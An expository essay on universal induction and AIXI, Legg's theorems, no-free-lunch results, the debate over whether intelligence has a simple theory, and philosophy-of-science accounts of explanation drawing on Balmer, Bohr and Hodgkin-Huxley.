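Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence. Other researchers have tried to define an ideal learner without modelling people. The best-known definition fits on one line and covers every pattern that a computer program could produce. No computer can run that learner, so the definition doesn't settle whether one that people could build might be equally simple.

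### Solomonoff induction

Intelligence tests often ask people to continue a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10. *Universal Intelligence* points out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth term is 58. People prefer 10 because "add 2 each time" is simpler. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into an exact rule, now called Solomonoff induction.

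The learner keeps every program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the total weight as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output starts with x

Here x is the sequence so far and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The programs run on a fixed universal computer, U, known as the reference machine. If someone fed U a series of coin tosses as its program, M(x) would be the chance that the output started with x. The probability that the next symbol is b is then

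M(xb) / M(x)

where xb is the sequence x followed by b.

Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit them, though in reality infinitely many would. A 10-bit program continues the alternation, and a 15-bit program prints only 1s from now on. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the learner assigns a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, to the next symbol being 0. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the learner uses only the longer one for all further predictions.

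This rule limits how many mistakes the learner can make. Suppose the learner always guesses the symbol with more weight behind it, and the shortest program for the true sequence is 1,000 bits long. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong symbol held at least that much. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program's weight of 2^(−1000) is never eliminated. The learner can therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. Hutter describes a similar result for sequences with some randomness. If a computable probability distribution produced the data, the learner's probabilities rapidly approach the true ones.

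### An agent that acts

A predictor only watches, while an intelligent agent also has to choose what to do. Hutter extended Solomonoff's rule to an agent called AIXI. In each cycle AIXI takes an action a, and then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. Hutter's formula for its next action is

```
a_k = arg max Σ  …  max Σ  [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))
        a_k  o_k r_k    a_m o_m r_m            q
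```

Here k is the present cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. Each q is a program for a possible world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The final sum includes the programs that, given the actions a_1 to a_m, would produce exactly the observations and rewards o_1 r_1 to o_m r_m. Each "max" picks the best action for a cycle, and each sum before the bracket runs over everything the agent might perceive in that cycle. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

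The formula is easier to read from right to left. The final sum is Solomonoff's weighting again, but over programs for worlds instead of programs for sequences. The bracketed term is the total reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums make AIXI plan ahead by working out what might follow each action, what it would then do, and so on to the end of its life.

*Universal Intelligence* gives an example of why planning matters. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which earns a small reward, or climb, which earns nothing. If it climbs, it can slide down on the next turn, which earns 16 times the reward for resting. An agent that maximises only its next reward will never climb. AIXI would climb once it had enough evidence that its world worked this way.

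Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to turn their verbal definition of intelligence into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. E is the set of all computable environments in which total reward never exceeds 1, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The score is an average because a sensible choice can fail in any one environment. In Legg and Hutter's example, a man offers a player twenty $10 notes one at a time, and the player gets each note by saying "yes". The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note. An intelligent player will say "yes" to it and be killed, though a very dim one might survive by saying "no".

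Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score. It does extremely well at chess but can't do anything else, and chess has little weight because its rules take many bits to state. A crude program that records which actions have been rewarded, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. AIXI gets the highest possible score, as expected, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from it.

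### Short formulas that nobody can compute

All three formulas are short and have no parameters to fit to data, although the user must choose the reference machine, the agent's lifespan, and the possible actions and perceptions. A short program can also produce better and better estimates of M(x). It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds the weight of each one whose output starts with x. The estimate never falls, and it gets arbitrarily close to M(x). But nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x on the next.

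AIXI is even harder to compute. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the weighted mixture of worlds can be estimated from below in this way, but that AIXI itself can't. AIXI has to compare actions, and an action that is ahead now may fall behind as more programs produce output. The score Υ isn't computable either, since it depends on K.

In 2009, Hutter described AIXI as solving all the conceptual problems of AI, leaving "only" computational ones. He compared it to quantum electrodynamics, which is in principle a complete theory of all chemical processes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also presents AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence, but treats its incomputability as the main difficulty. Hutter's comparison suggests why this matters, since the equations of quantum electrodynamics, even if correct, give little help to a biochemist who wants to know how an enzyme works.

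Much of what we need to explain about a real mind is how it copes without considering every possibility. The AIXI formula contains no memory system, no attention and no learning rule that a brain could use. Legg and Hutter deliberately left such things out. Their measure scores an agent only on how well it performs, so a clever algorithm and an impossibly large table of answers get the same score if they perform equally well. The measure therefore can't explain the difference between them.

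Real minds also start with knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by universal AI, although an ordinary self-driving system would do worse than universal AI in worlds without roads. A newborn deer mouse inherits some knowledge of burrows, while AIXI would have to learn about them from experience. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well people would score on their measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so they suggest that some machine learning algorithms might score higher than people.

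The theory also assumes that reward comes from outside the agent as a number, while an animal's brain has to work out which situations are good or bad for it. Legg and Hutter concede that reward might belong inside the agent, but an agent in full control of its reward could give itself the maximum, as a person might by taking drugs. Finally, AIXI is not part of its world. It considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* tries to fix this by defining an ideal agent that is part of its environment.

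### What depends on the reference machine

Changing the reference machine does limited harm to Solomonoff's predictor. If programs for the old machine need a 100-bit interpreter to run on the new one, the upper bound on the predictor's mistakes rises by 100.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such protection. They constructed a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one world. This world is normal as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever.

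Suppose this world starts with 100 times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities together, and that rewards add up to at most 1. An agent that has always done nothing has seen exactly what it would have seen in a normal world, so it has no evidence against the threat. It therefore assigns a probability of 100/101 to ending up in hell if it acts, and its expected reward from acting is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. If it expects even 0.02 from doing nothing, it will go on doing nothing and never learn that the threat is false. Yet programs for the old machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the new one, and a pure predictor would make only about seven extra mistakes.

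With some machines, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Another machine scrambles the agent's actions at random, so that over a lifetime of fixed length every action looks equally good. Leike and Hutter also showed that an AIXI built with one machine can get close to the lowest possible intelligence score when measured with another, and that a policy of doing nothing can get close to the highest. They concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective".

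An older argument for AIXI also fails. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, however bad, because for any policy there are environments that reward it and punish any departure from it.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in these proofs are unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected in 2007 that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and the later results don't refute this. But nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. One proposal is to allow only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short interpreter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

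AIXI explores too little, so it may never correct a bad starting assumption. Leike and Hutter describe a version that explores more and eventually does well, whichever universal Turing machine defines its starting assumptions. However, this version sometimes has to try actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Legg's theorems

Solomonoff induction is not computable, so nobody can run it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that in one sense no computable learner is almost as general and almost as elegant.

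Legg's predictors are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and always produce a guess about the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data. Every sequence that a program can generate has a predictor that learns it by running that program. Simple predictors can learn some very complicated sequences. For example, the predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even if it begins with a billion random digits.

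But every predictor fails on some sequence. To find one, run the predictor and always make the next symbol the opposite of its guess. Consider a predictor that guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie:

| Sequence so far | Predictor's guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0, because of the tie | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0, because of the tie | 1 |
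| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0, because of the tie | 1 |

This predictor gets every symbol of the sequence 101010… wrong. A programmer could add a check for alternating symbols, but the same procedure would then produce a sequence that the improved version always gets wrong. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, so its chance of being right is never appreciably better than half.

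The program for the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a few lines that flip its guesses. If the predictor is p, the sequence therefore has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of those few lines. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. It follows that

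K(p) + c > n

and the predictor must itself have a complexity of about n or more. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a 1,000-bit program must contain roughly 1,000 bits or more.

Legg also showed that a predictor of about this size exists. It runs every program of up to n bits side by side. Some of these programs eventually stop printing. To avoid waiting for them forever, the predictor stores the number of programs that never stop. Once that many have printed enough symbols, it picks one that agrees with the data and copies its next symbol. Storing the number takes a little more than n bits. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant for the rest of its code.

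Legg's last theorem limits our ability to find such a predictor by proof. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving mathematical statements. For any consistent formal system that can express statements about predictors, there is a limit on n beyond which the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If there were no limit, someone could write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one for a given large n, then prints the predictor. The program would need to contain only the rules of the system and the number n, and n takes about log₂ n bits to write down. Yet the predictor it prints must have a complexity of about n. For a large enough n that is a contradiction, much like the one that rules out a program for calculating K. Legg estimated that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable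 choices of system and machine.

Legg concluded that very powerful computable learners must be complex, and that beyond some point people will have to develop them mainly by experiment. He argued that the same applies to agents that act, because they have to predict the results of their actions.

### Why a short learner is still possible

Lemma 6.2 in the same paper greatly limits how far these theorems count against a simple general learner. Legg showed that one fixed, short program learns every sequence, however complex, that some program can generate fast enough to print the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, for every n beyond some point.

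After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It keeps the programs that have printed at least n + 1 symbols and agree with all the data so far. It then takes the first of these in a fixed order and predicts the next symbol that program printed. Eventually n exceeds the length of a program that generates the true sequence. From then on, that program is always among the candidates, and any wrong program ahead of it is eliminated at its first mistake.

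By the 300th symbol, the limit of 2^n steps exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, and Legg could have used a much larger limit, such as 2^(2^n). So nobody could compute in practice the sequences that only a complex predictor can learn. If some feasible process could generate the patterns in the world, Legg's theorems don't show that a learner of those patterns has to be complicated.

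The short program is too slow to be practical, though. After 50 symbols it has to run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, or 5 × 10^30 steps altogether. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 160,000 years to guess the next symbol. The program therefore doesn't meet the requirement set by Salamon and colleagues, who asked for principles that yield efficient algorithms.

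A short learner can predict every feasible sequence if its computing time is unlimited, but a fast learner must fail on some of them. Legg notes that the flipping argument also works if complexity includes computing time, because flipping a guess takes almost no time. Any fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is almost as fast to generate.

This would be a serious weakness only if the missed sequences were common or important. Producing one by Legg's method requires running a copy of the learner and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Weather isn't produced this way, although a good poker player may try something similar against an opponent. How much a fast and simple learner can achieve therefore depends on which patterns the world contains.

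### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general learning even more directly. In David Wolpert's 1996 version, a learner sees examples labelled with one of two answers and has to label new ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result by saying that every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible problems of this kind. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often use such theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should focus on particular domains.

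The proof works by counting the rules that fit what the learner has seen. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) imagine an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to say what 0 gives. There are 19^16 rules that fit these three observations, and exactly 19^15 of them give each possible answer. So if every rule is equally likely, the learner has no more reason to choose 0, the answer most people would guess, than any other number in the range.

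Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we use experience to learn which rules to expect, because learning what kinds of problem to expect is itself a learning problem. They illustrate this with a model of evolution. Each creature in a huge population has one fixed rule, and every day the environment tests all of them on one number and kills those that get it wrong. The correct rule leaves every number unchanged. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three numbers. But if the original population contained every possible rule equally often, only one survivor in 19 will pass a test on a new number, so selection hasn't improved the population's performance on untested numbers. For evolution to do better, some rules must be more common than others from the start.

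Legg and Hutter reply that these theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't treat all environments as equally likely. Dominitz and Manski think this unequal weighting has no solid justification. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) goes further than Legg and Hutter and calls the assumption of equal likelihood misguided and absurd for any real situation. In a world drawn at random from all possible worlds, the sun would be as likely as not to rise tomorrow, whatever it had done before. The treatise argues that Solomonoff induction can learn in general if the world has some structure, and that nobody has to specify the kind of structure in advance.

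Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that real problems are not random draws. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least 100 bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(−99), or about one in 600 billion billion billion. Yet when they used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, most of the labels took up far less space than random labels would. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advert clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, although the images looked nothing like photographs. Language models also gave higher probability to simpler number sequences, even before training.

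This makes it hard to believe that each domain needs its own learner. As with sloppy models, though, people may have chosen problems in which they expected a pattern. The evidence also can't prove that the future will be like the past. Ebtekar and colleagues are right that any such proof would have to assume its conclusion, as David Hume pointed out. But everyone makes that assumption, including people who cite the no-free-lunch theorems, so it isn't a special problem for general learners.

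Ebtekar and colleagues accept that some starting preference is unavoidable and propose a different one, which favours programs that are short for someone with access to all the information already available. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but "text of Hamlet" is a short description for a reader who has memorised the play or knows where to find it. They prove that another method can predict better than this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that it already contains extra information about the answers. They also think the best current AI systems roughly approximate the ideal, though they call the evidence preliminary.

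Their proposal makes the reference machine less arbitrary, since it now represents what a particular learner knows. But calling the learner's description "short" then means less, because the rule for learning may still fit on one line while the information it relies on could fill a library or a genome. Cosmides and Tooby could accept a simple learner on those terms, with evolution supplying much of the information.

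### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a mindset he called "realism about rationality", which holds that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Anyone who knows an object's mass and velocity can multiply them to get its momentum. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write down a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and everything around it. Ngo was sceptical of realism about rationality and thought intelligence was more like fitness.

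One reason he gave was that intelligence is messy in people, animals and neural networks. He acknowledged that people cope with many things evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that something general is at work. But an animal can also thrive in a new environment without its fitness being easy to calculate. He set AIXI aside as a brute-force approach, for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology.

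Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that Ngo was looking for simplicity in the wrong place. People expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents, but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one continent among countless others. Similarly, a theory of all possible minds may be simple even if the human brain is full of accidental details. Kosoy also pointed out that fitness has a good definition, the expected number of an organism's descendants, and that biologists study evolution with mathematical models.

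Ngo answered that one could define intelligence in the same way, as expected performance over a wide range of tasks. He wanted a model of how intelligence works, and such a definition only gives a way to measure it. This is a fair description of Legg and Hutter's score. Ngo added that an abstract theory of evolution is true but doesn't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy thought cryptography was a better comparison. In the 1960s it might have looked too messy for much theory, yet cryptographers can now use theory to work out what kind of security a code can offer and which assumptions that security depends on. Kosoy counted Solomonoff induction and AIXI as part of the foundation for a theory of intelligence, but thought the foundation also had to include limits on computation.

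Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the theory of ideal agents, rejected the choice Ngo had offered. He thought rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Biologists find fitness indispensable even though they can't calculate it from an organism's traits. Before Darwin, someone who noticed how much different animals have in common would have had good reason to look for a theory of evolution, even if its central concept turned out to be untidy. Demski saw research on rational agents as a similar search.

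In response, Ngo separated the question of how intelligence functions from the question of what its nature is, which he thought he had confused. Physicists studying electricity, for example, worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that the current in a wire is a flow of electrons. Ngo now said that the research he had criticised was about the nature of intelligence, and that he doubted its method of studying what happens as intelligence increases without limit. Some concepts stop making sense at that extreme. It is unclear, for instance, what a perfectly fit organism would be, or whether biologists would have discovered evolution by trying to imagine one. Ngo expected researchers to learn more about the nature of intelligence by studying how it functions.

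Demski agreed in part, but objected that much of the research started from the ideal in order to make it more realistic. One example was logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It still needs an enormous amount of computing power, but unlike Solomonoff induction it is computable. Ngo replied that this wouldn't help if the ideal was incoherent. Demski thought the ideal had already proved useful, since probability theory began with idealised gambling games and now helps statisticians with much messier problems.

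Leike and Hutter's results suggest that Ngo's worry about the limit is better founded for agents than for predictors. Two perfect predictors with different reference machines will eventually agree about any long computable sequence, after a limited number of mistakes, but two perfect agents may never agree, because one may explore the world while the other does nothing for its entire life.

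## The difference between describing and explaining

Ngo wanted a model of how intelligence works, not only a way to measure it. In the philosophy of science, this is the difference between explanation and description. A description states how a system behaves, while an explanation shows why it behaves that way, and so how it would behave if conditions changed. For example, physicists could describe the light from hydrogen very accurately for 28 years before anyone could explain it.

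Hot hydrogen gives off light at certain sharp wavelengths, called lines, four of which are easy to see. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, gave a formula for them:

λ = b × m² / (m² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength, m is 3, 4, 5 or 6, and b is a constant of 364.56 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), which Balmer fitted to earlier measurements. For m = 3, the formula gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.21 nm, and the measured value was 656.21. For m = 4, it gives 364.56 × 16/12 = 486.08 nm, and the measured value was 486.07.

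For m = 7, the formula gives a line at 396.97 nm. Balmer didn't know of a line there and thought the formula might not hold that far. A colleague then told him that observers had already measured this line and several others in the ultraviolet, and the formula came within 0.3 nm of all of them. But Thompson points out in *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence* that nothing in the formula has a physical interpretation. Balmer had found it by looking for a pattern in the numbers.

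He also guessed that replacing the 4 with n², for other whole numbers n, might extend the formula to other lines. With n = 3, his version puts the first line of a new series at 833 nm. Friedrich Paschen observed another hydrogen series in the infrared in 1908, but its first line is at 1,875 nm.

Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, started from a picture of the atom in which electrons circle a small, heavy nucleus. According to the physics of the time, a circling electron should radiate energy continuously and spiral into the nucleus. Bohr assumed instead that it can stay only in certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the atom gives off light when the electron drops from one orbit to a lower one. The frequency of the light from a drop between orbits m and n is then

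f = R × (1/n² − 1/m²), where R = 2π² m_e e⁴ / h³

Here m_e and e are the electron's mass and charge, and h is Planck's constant, which physicists knew from other experiments. If n = 2, this is Balmer's formula, written for frequencies instead of wavelengths. R equals 4c/b, where c is the speed of light.

Balmer needed hydrogen's spectral lines to find his constant, but Bohr could calculate it without them. The lines give R = 3.290 × 10^15 per second. Bohr's values for m_e, e and h give about 3.1 × 10^15, which is 6% lower and a much worse fit than Balmer's. But an error of 1% in the electron's charge changes Bohr's result by about 5%. He judged that the gap was within the uncertainty of the measurements, and the gap disappears when modern values are used.

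Bohr's theory also covered cases that Balmer's formula did not. With n = 3, it gives Paschen's series at the right wavelengths. Astronomers had seen puzzling lines in the spectrum of the star Zeta Puppis, and people generally attributed them to hydrogen. Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which makes R four times as large. A drop from orbit 7 to orbit 4 then gives a line at 541 nm, where hydrogen has none. A drop from orbit 6 to orbit 4 gives a line that almost coincides with hydrogen's red line.

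Bohr's theory also explained why astronomers had seen 33 lines of Balmer's series when experimenters had seen only 12 in vacuum tubes. The higher orbits are very wide, and Bohr calculated that the orbit needed for the 33rd line would fit only in a gas far thinner than the gas in the tubes.

Bohr connected the spectral lines to the charge of the nucleus, the properties of the electron and the density of the gas, so anyone could work out what would happen if one of these were different. He had little justification for the numbered orbits except that they worked, and physicists later gave up the idea that electrons follow orbits at all. A theory can apparently explain a good deal even if parts of it are wrong.

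### Laws, shadows and barometers

Carl Hempel's account of explanation was the most influential of the mid-twentieth century. He held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the particular facts of the case. Bohr's treatment of hydrogen fits this account well, since he derived its spectral lines from a few assumptions and some measured constants.

The standard counterexample to Hempel's account is a flagpole. If the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, the pole's shadow is 10 / tan 40° = 11.9 metres long. This derivation explains the length of the shadow. But the same law also lets us derive the pole's height from its shadow, 11.9 × tan 40° = 10 metres, and on Hempel's account that would explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. It doesn't, because the pole's height was chosen by whoever made it.

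Balmer's formula poses a similar problem for Hempel's account. It holds for hydrogen everywhere, so it looks like a law, and we can derive hydrogen's red spectral line from it. If a reliable regularity is enough for a law, the formula explains the line under that account.

The philosopher James Woodward proposed a test that deals with both cases. He argued that an explanation has to show what would happen under an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but tilting the ground to lengthen the shadow would not make the pole taller. Thompson quotes a similar example from the philosopher David Kaplan. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain. Balmer's formula contains nothing to intervene on, since m only numbers the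 lines and b is fixed.

Aspirin is a harder case for Woodward. Doctors knew from the 1890s that aspirin relieves pain, and they could confirm it by giving people the drug. But nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins. Before then, "she took an aspirin" passed Woodward's test as an explanation of why a headache had gone, though it left out what most people would want to know. Woodward can reply that explanations have degrees, and that the prostaglandin explanation is deeper because it answers more questions about what would happen, such as which other drugs would work. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but the number of such questions one can answer then depends on how much of the mechanism one knows.

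### Parts of a mechanism

Kaplan and his fellow philosopher Carl Craver think that explanation in neuroscience requires a mechanism, meaning a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), they argue that a mathematical model explains something only if its variables plausibly correspond to real components or activities in the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between those variables plausibly correspond to causal relations.

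One of their test cases is a model of finger movements by Haken, Kelso and Bunz. If people wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, their fingers suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. The model is

rate of change of φ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where φ measures how far the fingers are out of step. It is 0° for mirror-image movement and 180° for parallel movement, and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Near 180°, a small deviation δ changes at the rate (a − 4b) × δ. The deviation dies away while b is more than a quarter of a, and grows once b is less, so at that point the fingers must switch.

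The equation has no terms for muscles, nerves or brain areas, and Kaplan and Craver conclude that it describes the switch without explaining it. Gervais traces this "mere description" worry to the idea that such models explain because they predict future states from regularities and earlier conditions. A barometer lets us predict the weather in the same way, but it doesn't explain the weather.

The model's defenders can say that it does more than a barometer. Just before the switch, a − 4b is close to zero, so the fingers should take longer to recover from a nudge, and experimenters later found that they do. The equation therefore correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the speed or nudges a finger, but it can't predict what would happen if a surgeon cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain, because nothing in it corresponds to those fibres.

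Models can meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement to different degrees. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, writes that models have explanatory force "to the extent that" they describe the responsible mechanisms, so even a rough sketch of a mechanism explains something. What counts as a part is less clear when the system is a computer. Thompson notes that a deep learning system works on the same principles whichever type of chip it runs on, so a list of the chip's parts would be the wrong explanation. A mechanist could treat the network's units and connections as the parts, but Thompson thinks a theory of explanation for both brains and AI should stop focusing on physical computation.

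### When leaving out the mechanism helps

Some philosophers argue that a model can explain because it leaves the mechanism out. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) defended this view with examples such as R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 100 females and 50 males, and they produce 300 young. Each has one mother and one father, so the average female has three young and the average male has six. Parents who produce extra sons will therefore have more grandchildren, so sons will become more common until the numbers are equal.

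This argument leaves out how an animal's sex is determined. In mammals it depends on the father's sperm, in birds on the mother's egg, and in crocodiles on the temperature of the nest. A biologist who described all three mechanisms in detail would not have explained why such different animals have similar ratios. Batterman and Rice argue that a "minimal model" like Fisher's explains the pattern because we can show that the omitted details make no difference to it, much as physicists use universality to explain why water and magnets behave alike. On their account, the model doesn't have to resemble the animals in any other way.

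The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2015 that this brings back the problem of the flagpole. If the model and the animals only belong to the same class, it is unclear why the model explains the animals and the animals don't explain the model. He also suspected that the explanation still depended on the features they share. Fisher's case supports him. The argument works because real animals have one mother and one father, and because males compete for mates across the whole population. But in some fig wasps, brothers compete mainly with each other, and their mothers produce mostly daughters.

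*Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), an earlier paper by Chirimuuta, brings the idea into neuroscience. It discusses operations that neurons in many different circuits seem to perform. One of them is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is roughly

D / (s + N)

where D is the neuron's own input, N is the total activity of its neighbours and s is a constant. Suppose D is 10, s is 10 and N is 90, so the response is 0.10. If the whole scene becomes ten times brighter, D and N rise to 100 and 900, but the response rises only to 0.11. The neuron can therefore signal how bright its patch is compared with the surroundings without exceeding its limited range of firing rates.

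Researchers have found normalisation in the visual systems of mammals and in the part of a fly's brain that handles smell, and different cellular machinery carries it out in different places. Chirimuuta argues that the machinery therefore does little to explain why normalisation is so common, and that a better explanation is that it encodes information efficiently. A mechanist can object that an operation's usefulness doesn't show how a neuron performs it, or even that the neuron does, since many useful operations may never have evolved.

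The philosopher Lauren Ross makes a related argument in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015). Some neurons with quite different sets of molecular channels all start firing very slowly when the current they receive just passes a threshold. Mathematicians can reduce detailed models of all these neurons to one short equation. Ross thinks the equation explains the shared behaviour, even though it doesn't meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Craver and Kaplan have since denied that they want as much detail as possible. They say an explanation should include only details that make a difference to the behaviour in question.

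That reply brings the two sides closer, but anyone who proposes a minimal model must still show that the details it omits don't matter. In Ross's example, the mathematicians did this by starting with detailed models and showing that the differences between them didn't matter. Somebody who proposes a short formula for intelligence and leaves out the brain has not done so.

### The nerve impulse

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse that travels along a nerve fibre. They worked with a squid's giant nerve fibre, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. They kept the voltage across its membrane fixed, measured the current, and changed the amount of sodium outside to separate the current that sodium carried from the rest. Their main equation is

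I = C dV/dt + g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) + g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) + g_L (V − E_L)

Here, I is the total current, V is the voltage, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and everything else. Each g is a maximum conductance, which measures how easily its current can flow, and each E is the voltage at which its current would stop. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time.

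After a change in voltage, potassium current rises slowly at first and then quickly, and n⁴ reproduces this. It is about 0.06 when n is 0.5 and about 0.66 when n is 0.9. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium might pass only when four particles in the membrane are all in the right place. If each particle is independently in place with probability n, the chance that all four are is n⁴.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to experiments at fixed voltages, then used them to calculate a travelling impulse. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. But they warned that this agreement was not evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes over time. They thought equations of a very different form might have fitted equally well, and that the success of their own equations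 was no evidence for the four particles.

Their caution was justified. They had noticed that a fifth or sixth power might fit the potassium current better, but decided that the improvement wasn't worth the complication. *Enhancing the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2015) describes later experiments by Cole and Moore in which the sixth power fitted best. But potassium passes through channels in the nerve fibre that turned out to have four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor. Inferring the number of subunits from the best-fitting power would therefore have given the wrong answer.

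Other evidence came from studying the channels directly. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann published recordings of the current through single channels, which open and close abruptly. The smooth curves in the equations are averages over a great many channels. In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues published the structure of a bacterial potassium channel, which has four subunits around a central pore. Sodium channels fit the equations less well. They have four voltage sensors, whereas m³ suggests three. The process that shuts them off, represented by h, also depends on the process that opens them, but the equations treat the two as independent.

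The same equations therefore explained the impulse but only described the changes in permeability. They showed how flows of sodium and potassium produce an impulse, and how changing the amount of sodium outside the cell would affect it. They did not show why the membrane lets more sodium through when the voltage changes. Craver has argued that the model was deficient as an explanation because it revealed so little about the molecules. The philosopher Arnon Levy replied that this omission is deliberate, and that the model explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events. Levy's view fits the impulse better, while Craver's fits the changes in permeability.

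Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott's textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* sorts models into three kinds. Descriptive models summarise data compactly to show what a system does. Mechanistic models use known anatomy, physiology and circuitry to show how it does this. Interpretive models use principles such as efficient coding to show why it works that way. For a neuron in the visual cortex, a descriptive model might give the pattern of light and dark that makes it fire most, a mechanistic model the connections that produce this preference, and an interpretive model the advantage of having such neurons.

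By this division, Centaur is a descriptive model, since it is a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Universal induction is closer to an interpretive model because it concerns how an agent ought to predict. An interpretive model can correctly identify what a brain's design is good for without explaining how the brain works.

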